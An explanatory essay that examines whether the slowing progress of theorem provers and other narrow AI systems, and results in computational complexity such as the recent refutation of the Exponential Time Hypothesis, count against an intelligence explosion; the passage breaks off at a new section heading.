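# Do theorem provers and other narrow AI systems show that an intelligence explosion will not happen?

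## The objection and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in the ability of machines, in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build a better one faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Some skeptics object that AI's track record is discouraging. They say that theorem provers, game programs and commercial AI products improved quickly at first, then met problems whose difficulty rose exponentially, and after that improved less and less for each additional unit of effort. They expect an AI that worked on improving AI to run into the same trouble.

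People also call the idea "the singularity", a looser term. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived. In response, the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) argued that the term has two parts, machines that repeatedly improve themselves and machines that exceed human intelligence, and that OpenAI's systems meet neither condition.

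### Good's argument

Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

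"Unquestionably" is too strong, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* showed precisely why. Let f(x, y) be the time that a designer of intelligence x needs to build a machine of intelligence y. Given Good's definition, it is reasonable to think that smarter designers build any *given* machine sooner, so f falls as x rises with y fixed. An explosion instead requires that f(x, x+1) fall as x rises, which means that each machine must build its successor faster than its predecessor built it.

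Progress can slow down even if each generation of machines is a much better designer than the last. In the commenter's example, a designer at level x needs f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²) units of time to build a machine at level y, where e is about 2.72. A level-1 designer then needs about 20 units of time to build a level-2 machine, which needs about 148 to build a level-3 machine, which needs about 1,100 to build a level-4 machine. Yet the level-3 machine builds the level-4 machine some 3,000 times faster than the level-1 designer could. Good's passage doesn't rule out such a pattern, though it doesn't make it likely either. The formula is invented, and whether real AI research resembles it is a question of fact.

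### Self-improvement, narrow AI and theorem provers

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. For example, a program would be improving itself recursively if it rewrote its own learning algorithm and then used the new algorithm to find the next rewrite. A chess program that gets better at chess by learning from its games is doing only ordinary learning.

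METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a research note from an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found that some commentators apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from a model's abilities to model improvement, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no humans at all. As defined above, recursive self-improvement can go on for years without an explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten drew a comparison with a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially without its owner ever experiencing a "wealth explosion".

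Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task. In 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves wrote that a program that plays excellent chess cannot use that skill in other games. They also wrote that the best medical diagnosis programs of the time contained detailed knowledge of the body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

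An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof of a given statement without human help. The user supplies the statement and a set of assumptions, and the program looks for a chain of steps from the assumptions to the statement in which every step obeys a fixed rule of logic. Provers are attractive evidence in this dispute because people associate proving theorems with high intelligence, and because the results leave little room for opinion. The program either finds a proof or does not, and another program can check the steps. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion drew a much weaker conclusion from provers than the objection does. This commenter proposed mathematical software as a stepping stone to general AI, observed that the provers of the day managed only relatively simple proofs and nothing like Fermat's Last Theorem, and suggested that the difficulty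 of building better ones might teach something about the difficulty of building general AI.

### Four premises

Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Problems of the kind that narrow AI systems solve become exponentially harder as they grow.
2. For that reason the systems' gains slowed, although the computing power and research effort behind them kept growing.
3. Returns that diminish in this way are too weak for self-improvement to run away.
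4. Designing better AI is a task of the same kind.

Therefore an AI that set about improving itself would make smaller and smaller gains, and no intelligence explosion would follow.

The objection depends more on premises 3 and 4 than on premise 1. If premise 1 is false and the problems are easier than they look, the historical record in premise 2 could still be accurate but have some other cause, such as researchers leaving the field. The skeptic would need a new explanation for the record but could still cite it as evidence. If premise 3 is false and designing AI is unlike proving theorems, then even a complete and correct history of theorem proving has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. And if premise 4 is false and a feedback loop can run away despite diminishing returns, it hardly matters how alike the tasks are.

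A skeptic can also accept superhuman machines and deny only that they would arrive through an accelerating loop or set one off. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable.

### Four claims that people confuse

The claim that AI is "hitting a wall" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

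Sometimes the claim is that ability has a ceiling, a level that no amount of input can take a system past. A program that correctly answers every question on an exam cannot score higher on a computer a million times faster. Intelligence may well have a ceiling too, if only one set by physics. How much that matters depends on how high the ceiling is. Walsh grants that there is no reason to think humans are close to it, and adds that there is equally little reason to think it is far above us. If the ceiling is high, an explosion could still run for a long time before it stopped.

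When resource requirements rise exponentially, by contrast, each step requires a fixed multiple of what the previous one did. If each level of ability requires ten times the resources of the last, and level 1 requires 10 units, then level 3 requires 1,000 and level 9 requires a billion. This example has no ceiling. Anyone with a billion units can reach level 9, and someone whose resources grow tenfold every year gains one level a year indefinitely.

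Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of input brings less improvement than the one before, though improvement need not stop. Exponentially rising input requirements are a severe case, but diminishing returns are often much milder. If a system's ability is the square root of its input, for example, the first 100 units bring it to 10, the next 100 add about 4.1, and the 100 after that add about 3.2. This system can always double its ability by quadrupling its input. Under the tenfold rule, by contrast, going from level 3 to level 6 multiplies the required input by a thousand, and going from level 6 to level 12 multiplies it by a million.

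Slowing progress over time is different from diminishing returns, and either can occur without the other. If the square-root system gets 100 units of input in the first year and four times as much each year after that, its ability goes 10, 20, 40, 80, doubling every year despite diminishing returns. A system that gains one point per unit of input has constant returns, but its yearly gains shrink if its funders add 50 units one year, 40 the next and 30 the year after. So a graph of ability against time cannot establish diminishing returns unless we also know how much input the system received.

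Whether returns appear to diminish depends on the measure of intelligence, so a claim that they have diminished means little without a stated unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, the series 10, 20, 40, 80 rises by a larger number of points at each step, but it always doubles, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each time.

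To succeed, the objection must show that returns diminish steeply enough to prevent an explosion, since people who take an explosion seriously agree that returns diminish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, examines whether the feedback from increasingly capable systems working on AI software outweighs the diminishing returns to that work.

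### Who argues for what

The four premises come from several authors. None of them argues mainly from theorem provers, and each defends some of the premises more carefully than others.

Walsh makes the most general claim about the record. He writes that believers in a singularity typically suppose each generation of AI will be some constant fraction better than the last, while "most of our AI systems" have shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and then great difficulty. He thinks this helps to explain why early AI researchers were so overconfident. The passage is thin evidence because it names no system and gives no measurements. Walsh also moves from diminishing returns to a ceiling, which they do not imply. His illustration is a system whose every gain is half the previous one, so that it never doubles its starting intelligence.

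Walsh has a separate argument from computational complexity, the theory of how much computation a problem requires. He argues that even exponential growth in computing performance cannot keep up with a task whose computational demands grow faster, and that no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that much of the theory concerns worst cases, and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, methods that work well in practice without any guarantee. He replies that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem.

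The argument that Walsh ranks among his strongest fits oddly with premise 4. He distinguishes the intelligence to do a task from the ability to improve one's own intelligence at it. Deep learning became much better at recognising speech, but this did nothing to improve deep learning itself, which people still had to improve. That is a fair observation about the systems of 2016. But if the two abilities are so distinct, curves of chess or theorem-proving performance measure the wrong one, and it is unclear why anyone should extrapolate from them to self-improvement. Walsh would presumably reply that improving one's own intelligence is the harder of the two. He remarks that people find it much easier to learn a particular task than to learn how to learn.

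Felten applies the record more directly to Good's claim. Chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, and he argues that if designing better machines were like that, there would be no explosion. He says "We can't know for sure" whether machine design is like chess, but his background in complexity theory leads him to find it very plausible. His position is therefore that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably" and that the burden of proof is on those who expect an explosion. This is easier to defend than a prediction that no explosion will occur.

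The usual source for the idea that the problems themselves are exponentially difficult is *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), by the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet exact calculation remains impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Chemists approximate instead, and the computation required by even their fastest methods grows with the square of the size of the problem. Naam then supposes, "by analogy", that designing intelligence is at least that hard, and works out that self-improvement would peter out. His conclusion depends entirely on the analogy, and he offers no measurement of how the difficulty of designing minds grows.

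Naam does give one example of a real feedback loop. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones, and each doubling has taken roughly the same time. Naam counts this as evidence against a sudden takeoff. But it also means that growth has been exponential for decades, which is hard to reconcile with gains that shrink towards nothing.

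In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) described a "complexity brake": the deeper research into natural systems goes, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories it tends to need. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast a singularity for about 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write the software. That would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and they argued that the brake slows progress towards it. In AI Impacts' outline of the article, the brake applies to AI research as well as brain science, which brings it close to premise 4. AI Impacts also judged that claims this qualitative cannot settle whether progress will reach a particular point by a particular date.

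Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes, so much of the brain's apparent complexity must be repetition. He added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does the same things. The second point is the stronger one, because it removes the reason for thinking that AI must wait for neuroscience. Even if the brake is real, the argument for it covers only human scientists working towards the first very capable AI. Good's argument depends on whether the brake would also hold back a large number of machine researchers afterwards.

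Two other skeptics hold views close to this group's. François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that science advances only linearly although the number of scientists grows exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate for similar reasons. Motherboard's *The real threat is machine incompetence not intelligence* reports Alan Bundy's complaint that believers in the singularity picture intelligence as a single line, rather like IQ, along which AI is gradually advancing. Bundy is a professor of automated reasoning, the field that theorem provers belong to, but this complaint is different from the argument from provers.

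The closest to a complete statement of the objection comes from an opponent, the essayist Gwern. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the complexity objection in eight numbered steps and lists theorem proving among the hard tasks, alongside Go and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps but argues that each of the first five is questionable or false. The conclusion is that AI will have only small long-term consequences, which is a much stronger claim than that there will be no intelligence explosion. Walsh, for example, expects AI to have a large impact on work and war without a singularity. A rebuttal of Gwern's version may therefore leave the four premises unrefuted, particularly where it relies on the point that a slight advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in the world.

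## Why searching for proofs becomes exponentially hard, and what follows from that

Premise 1 holds that the problems narrow AI systems solve become exponentially harder as they grow. Theorem proving is a good test of this, because mathematicians have proved theorems about how hard it is. Some of these theorems show that it is extremely hard, but only for the hardest statements of a given length or for one particular method of proof. The objection requires a claim about the statements people actually want to settle.

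### How a prover searches

Many classical provers rely on resolution, a rule that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. The program first rewrites its assumptions as clauses. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. Resolution takes one clause that contains a statement and another that contains its denial, removes the statement and the denial, and joins what is left with "or". For example, it combines "A or B" and "not A or C" into "B or C". This is valid because if A is true, C must be true by the second clause, and if A is false, B must be true by the first.

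Suppose that Ann or Ben has the key to a door, and that the door will open if either of them has it. To prove that the door will open, the prover assumes that it won't and looks for a contradiction. It starts with four clauses:

1. Ann has the key, or Ben has the key.
2. Ann does not have the key, or the door will open.
3. Ben does not have the key, or the door will open.
4. The door will not open.

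The proof takes three steps. Resolving clauses 1 and 2 gives "Ben has the key, or the door will open". Resolving that with clause 3 gives "the door will open". Resolving that with clause 4 leaves an empty clause, which means the prover has reached a contradiction.

The hard part is knowing which three steps to take. At the start the prover can resolve four different pairs of clauses, and the four clauses that result make eight further steps possible. Most of those steps soon lead to a proof in this example, but in a large problem nearly all the possible steps don't, and the program has no sure way to tell which ones will. With n basic statements, it might have to consider 3^n clauses, since each statement can appear affirmed, denied or not at all. That is 27 clauses for the three statements about the door and about 3.5 billion for twenty statements.

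A program could also skip the proof and try every case. With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n cases. A computer that checks a billion cases a second gets through 30 variables in about a second and 60 variables in about 37 years. In about the same time, a computer a thousand times faster gets through 70 variables and one a million times faster gets through 80, because every ten extra variables multiply the number of cases by 1,024. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities to search as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion.

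The mathematician James Lighthill used the combinatorial explosion as an argument against AI in a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council. He wrote that early hopes for theorem proving had come to little because the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The philosophers Dean and Naibo quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* and say that the report contributed to the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest declined.

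Lighthill was right about programs that never change their method, but his sentence is only about computing power. A better method can help far more than a faster computer. A method that needed 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n would handle 120 variables in the time brute force takes to handle 60. Getting the same gain from hardware alone would require a computer about a quintillion times faster.

### What the theorems rule out

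Undecidability is the most sweeping of the negative results. First-order logic is the standard language for stating mathematical axioms, with phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of first-order axioms. Dean and Naibo point out that a finite set of such axioms is enough to formalise all of contemporary mathematics. So nobody will ever build a machine that can correctly determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

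Despite undecidability, a program that works through all possible resolution steps in a systematic order will eventually find a proof of any provable statement. If the statement has no proof, the program may run forever, and the user can't tell a hopeless search from a slow one. Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of statements, so it can't show that a particular conjecture is too hard. It also differs from exponential growth, because no computable formula, exponential or worse, limits how long the shortest proof of every provable statement can be. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, which Church and Turing ruled out. Undecidability restricts mathematicians as much as machines, unless human brains can do something that no algorithm can.

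A computer can solve any NP-complete problem, given enough time. One example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a formula makes the whole formula true. Such a choice is quick to check, even though it may be hard to find. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into SAT, so a quick algorithm for SAT would give a quick algorithm for all of them. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Another NP-complete problem is deciding whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most a given length, which is roughly what a theorem prover does.

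NP-completeness does not prove that a problem needs exponential time. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, and even if they are, it would follow only that no algorithm for SAT runs in a fixed power of the input length. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables would be consistent with P ≠ NP, and for 10,000 variables it would need 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10,000 for brute force. The hardness also depends on small details. The University of Maryland's *Good but still Exp Algorithms for 3SAT* notes that SAT is NP-complete if each clause may contain three variables, but in P if the limit is two.

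Some lower bounds don't depend on any unproved assumption. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and logicians have had an algorithm that decides every statement in it since the 1920s. Michael Rabin and Michael Fischer showed that any such algorithm takes more than exponential time on some statements. In a 1974 address called "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence", which Dean and Naibo quote at length, Rabin said that when a general-purpose prover is given a rather short sentence, the shortest proof will be impractically long "very often, perhaps even almost always". The theorem guarantees that there are infinitely many hard statements, but it doesn't establish how often they are ones a mathematician would care about.

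Armin Haken's 1985 theorem comes closest to supporting the objection, because it establishes exponential growth in proof length for a statement that anybody can see is true. The pigeonhole principle holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. To give a prover the case of 11 pigeons and 10 holes, we need 110 variables, one for each way of putting a pigeon in a hole. We also need 561 clauses, which require that every pigeon have a hole and that no two pigeons share one. The prover must then derive a contradiction. Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, so even a resolution prover that guessed every step correctly would have to write out exponentially many steps.

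People prove the pigeonhole principle in a line or two, by counting. Cook showed in 1976 that short formal proofs also exist if the prover may introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. It can then reduce the problem of 11 pigeons and 10 holes to one of 10 pigeons and 9 holes, and repeat the step until the problem is trivial. The length of the proof grows only as a fixed power of the number of holes. So the exponential growth comes from the limits of resolution, and adding this one rule avoids it.

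A skeptic can reply that the stronger system will also lack short proofs for some other family of true statements. Most complexity theorists would agree, but this too is a conjecture, because proving it for every proof system would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Dean and Naibo on open questions in mathematics

In 2025, Dean and Naibo used results like these to argue that advances in AI will not radically change how difficult it is to settle significant open mathematical questions. They represent finding proofs, a central goal of mathematics, as the problem of deciding whether a statement is provable from a set of axioms. The difficulty of finding proofs is then roughly the computational complexity of that problem. For many theories this complexity is very high, which they argue makes the problem inherently difficult on any hardware we could build and use.

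The weak step in the argument is inferring that a single question is hard because the whole class of statements is. The decision problem is hard because it covers infinitely many statements, including extremely complicated ones, but a mathematician trying to settle a particular conjecture has only one to deal with. Dean and Naibo are aware of this and allow that enough successes by machines could make their argument obsolete, so they turn to what machines have achieved so far.

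Dean and Naibo examined three successes: a prover's solution of the Robbins problem in algebra in 1996, a SAT solver's solution of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016, and a 2024 improvement to a bound on "cap sets", found by a search guided by a language model. They considered all three to be variants of brute force. Each question also amounted to asking whether some number has an easily checked property, so a long enough search must succeed if the answer is yes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, does not have this form, because checking individual numbers could never confirm it. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question lacking this form that a machine had settled. They judged significance by historically influential lists such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered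 a million dollars each.

That was a reasonable account of the evidence in 2025, but it is now out of date. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, mentions that a large team of AI agents constructed a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time (a "blowup"). These equations are the subject of one of the Millennium problems. He also describes an OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, sees the proof's main innovation in a new kind of code, which is very different from a list of cases.

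The theorems in Dean and Naibo's argument still hold, but the argument also assumes that the complexity of the general problem approximates the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask, and that assumption has failed. Dean and Naibo could still reply that the same machines have been unable to settle many significant questions. Aaronson remarks that P ≠ NP was absent from the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, "surely not for lack of trying".

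### From hard problems to weak AI

The broader argument is that complexity will keep AI from being powerful at anything. In Gwern's reconstruction, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard classes such as NP, and an agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals do, and the slightly larger rewards it gets make little difference in the long run. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.

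Gwern first replies that the complexity classes describe exact, general algorithms in the worst case, and agents rarely face the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 cities. The SAT solver Lingeling has solved a planning problem with more than 900,000 variables and 11 million clauses. This reply weakens premise 1 the most because, if it is right, a problem's size does not determine its difficulty.

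An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A near-optimal route is very useful to a delivery company, but approximation hardly helps a theorem prover, because one false step invalidates a proof. AI design seems more like route planning in this respect. Gwern's list of hard tasks includes training deep neural networks, but a network can be useful without being the best possible one.

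The chain's third step, that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems, faces a different objection. Complexity theory deliberately ignores how fast a given program runs on a given machine, and careful engineering can change that speed by several orders of magnitude. Agents can also acquire more hardware, and Gwern objects that Naam's model of self-improvement assumes a fixed amount. Software owners can also make copies. Producing a world champion at Go takes millions of children and fifteen or more years of training, whereas a copy of the Go program AlphaZero needs only another computer.

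How much these advantages are worth depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. If a task takes n² steps, a million times more computing power lets an agent handle problems 1,000 times larger. If it takes n³ steps, they can be 100 times larger. If it takes 2^n steps, the agent can handle only 20 more variables. Gwern writes that an agent able to "double or dectuple" the size of its problems has more than a slight lead. That is true, but when a problem takes 2^n steps, engineering and money can't keep doubling the size an agent can handle. Lighthill's argument holds here, and the reply succeeds only where difficulty grows more slowly or a better method exists.

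Some years earlier, in a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson made the related point that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so we can't infer from it which will do better. To outdo people, machines would only need rules of thumb that are less imperfect than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Finally, Gwern argues that a small advantage can bring a large reward. In chess, Elo ratings predict how often one player beats another. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. Gwern calculates that the program would win about 94% of single games against him and 99.8% of five-game matches, because small edges accumulate. Similarly, a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Gwern supposes that each additional neuron contributed less than the one before, but humans still remade the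 planet.

None of this bears on the claim that self-improvement would slow down. Both examples concern the value of an advantage somebody already has, while the dispute about an explosion depends on how much effort it takes to gain the next one.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, a skeptic who wanted to say that SAT is exponentially hard could appeal to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a respected conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three variables. Trying every case takes about 2^n steps for n variables, but researchers had found faster algorithms, and the best took about 1.31^n. For 100 variables that is roughly half a trillion steps, against more than 10^30 for brute force. According to the hypothesis, researchers might keep lowering the base of the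 exponential, but never below some fixed number greater than 1.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation that one of its models had found, and its rival Anthropic published a different one a few hours later. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both companies dated the discovery to 16 October, and that Anthropic's model found its core algorithm without human input. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, proof-assistant software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

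*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, and computer scientists write any such running time as 2^o(n). For any base above 1, even 1.000001, such an algorithm takes fewer steps than that base to the power n on all sufficiently large formulas, so no such base sets a floor on the running time. The algorithms also do more than the refutation required, because they count a formula's solutions instead of only determining whether it has one.

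Anthropic's method has an advantage only for very large formulas. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why, and how the method works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings it might share with the others. To count the solutions, the algorithm must multiply the matching entries from all the tables and add up the products over every possible choice of strings. It does this by rewriting the network as a sum of simpler ones, merging nodes into groups, and repeating these steps on the merged network.

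Each round of merging multiplies the exponent by 1/√2 (about 0.71) but squares the number of nodes required. Two rounds therefore halve the exponent and raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. If some saving required 1,000 nodes, halving the exponent would require 10^12 nodes, halving it again 10^48, and a third time 10^192. The √log n in the running time comes from this tradeoff.

Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with the help of Anthropic's models, calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithm is guaranteed to beat the best older ones. For 3-SAT in general, Anthropic's version needed about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Of the cases he considers, the threshold is lowest for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. It is still about 2^420 clauses, or roughly 10^126, while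 the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. He also proves that no algorithm built on the same plan can get the general threshold below about 2^6000 variables. The threshold for OpenAI's algorithm is even higher. Majdoddin notes that both companies say in their papers that nobody is meant to run these algorithms.

P versus NP also remains open. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems, such as those that take n² or n^100 steps. It would leave open the possibility of an algorithm that takes 2^(n/√log n) steps, which is far slower when n is large.

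### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false for 3-SAT if it is read strictly, as a claim that the number of steps must grow like some fixed number above 1 raised to the power n. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) shows that the same savings apply to nondeterministic computation in general, in which an idealised machine guesses an answer and then checks it. Searching for a proof that a checker will accept within a given number of steps is a computation of this sort, so it does not require exponential time in the strict sense either.

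The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already allowed progress on problems where it had looked impossible. Cluster Editing asks whether k changes are enough to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all connected to each other. For more than a decade, the best algorithm took about 1.62^k steps. Cao and Chen had conjectured that a 2^o(k) algorithm exists, but others had shown that this was impossible unless the hypothesis was false. Within weeks of the refutation, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) showed how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

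Researchers have not made the same progress on other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several in which the parts of the solution must be connected to one another. Expressing this requirement as a formula in the natural way takes about n log n variables, and the new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of only about √log n, which isn't enough to offset the additional variables.

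The new results don't contradict a looser reading of premise 1, which claims only that difficulty grows faster than any fixed power of the size. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990. Brunner and colleagues propose that the field fall back on it, and they prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 as the exponent. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99. Many lower bounds that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the older conjecture in slightly weaker form. For formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, for instance, the old bound ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the new one rules out n^0.49 and every other fixed power below one half. A skeptic loses very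 little by relying on the looser reading, and the arithmetic for any formula that fits in a computer hasn't changed since September 2026.

The skeptic does lose some of the authority that came with the conjecture. In *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"*, Indyk (2016) defended the use of a stronger version, under which longer clauses eventually leave almost no improvement on trying every case. His best guess, and that of most people he had discussed it with, was that the stronger version was true, although he added that this was "far from a universal opinion". It was disproved along with the weaker one. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had been a public doubter all along, told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also a conjecture, so a forecast that relies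 on it deserves less confidence for the same reason.

Even the loose version connects difficulty to size only in the worst case. The MIT lecture notes on SAT algorithms say that programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, but that some practical formulas still take exponential time. The number of variables is a poor guide to which formulas those are. A pigeonhole formula with 50 holes has 2,550 variables and is infeasible for a solver that relies on resolution alone, while Lingeling's planning problem had more than 350 times as many variables and was solvable. A skeptic who wants to explain why provers improved slowly therefore has to show that the problems people gave them were more like the pigeonhole formula than the planning problem, and complexity theory can't settle that.

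## How much provers and solvers improved before they learned from data

According to Premise 2, narrow systems improved less and less even as the computing power and research effort behind them kept growing. Theorem provers and SAT solvers have about seventy years of results to check this against. For most of that time, people wrote the search rules by hand, and the programs learned nothing from earlier proofs. Progress came with long stalls and sudden jumps, and how good it looks depends heavily on what one counts.

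### The Logic Theorist and EQP

In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist, which some historians call the first AI program. They tested it on the opening theorems of a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the target theorem. It first looked for a known theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables with other expressions. If that failed, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then the target" and tried to prove A instead. It could also combine "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C".

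After simulating the program by hand, Newell and Simon expected it to prove the theorems in the chapter. On a computer, it proved 38 of the first 52. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) ran the version published in 1956, which had probably never run on a machine before, and it proved 40. It failed to prove, among others, the rule that lets you regroup "p, or else q or r" as "p or q, or else r".

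These theorems were easy, since none of the 52 contains more than three basic statements and a truth table with eight rows is enough to confirm any of them. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported that a program built on different rules had proved more than 200 theorems of this kind from the same book in under an hour. The Logic Theorist also lacked a correct procedure for matching two formulas that both contain replaceable variables. That procedure, called unification, became standard after Robinson's 1965 paper on resolution. So the Logic Theorist stalled because of how it searched, and programs with better methods soon went further.

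The best-known success of the hand-designed provers came in October 1996, when EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had conjectured that three equations are enough to define it. Two of them are the rules that order and grouping make no difference to "or", and the third is that not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) always equals x. Good mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, had failed to settle the question. EQP's successful search took about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

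Such results stayed rare, partly because the Robbins conjecture suited a prover unusually well. The problem fits in three equations, and Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to derive any one of several simpler conditions, one of which EQP derived. Most mathematics gives a prover many more formulas to search. In *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) turned the theorems of a large formal library into problems for provers. The average problem contained 328 formulas, although the human proofs explicitly cited only about 12 facts each. Every irrelevant formula adds possible steps, and they suspect that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant formulas. Many proofs also need induction or a new concept, and a program that only manipulates equations can't supply either.

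### How SAT solvers learn from dead ends

The standard method for SAT solvers changed in the late 1990s. Until then, a solver typically guessed a value for one variable, worked out which other values the clauses then forced, and guessed again. When it reached a contradiction, it went back and reversed its latest guess. The newer method, conflict-driven clause learning, also works out which guesses caused the contradiction.

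Suppose a host is choosing guests under two rules. If Mia and Omar both come, Noor must come too. But the three can't all come. The solver guesses that Mia comes, then guesses about 20 other people, and then guesses that Omar comes. The first rule now requires Noor to come, and the second requires her to stay away.

A solver that only backtracks will assume that Omar stays away and carry on. If it later changes its guess about any of the other 20 people, it will try Omar again and hit the same contradiction. In the worst case it does this for every combination of the 20, which is about a million times. A clause-learning solver resolves the two rules and adds the resulting clause, "Mia stays away, or Omar stays away", to the formula. It then jumps back past the 20 irrelevant guesses to the point where it had decided on Mia. There the new clause immediately implies that Omar stays away, and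 it prevents the solver from trying Mia and Omar together again.

This is learning only in a narrow sense, because the solver deduces the clause from the formula it is solving and normally starts the next formula from scratch. Every learned clause follows by resolution, so pigeonhole formulas also remain exponentially hard for a solver that uses no other method of inference.

### The time leap experiment

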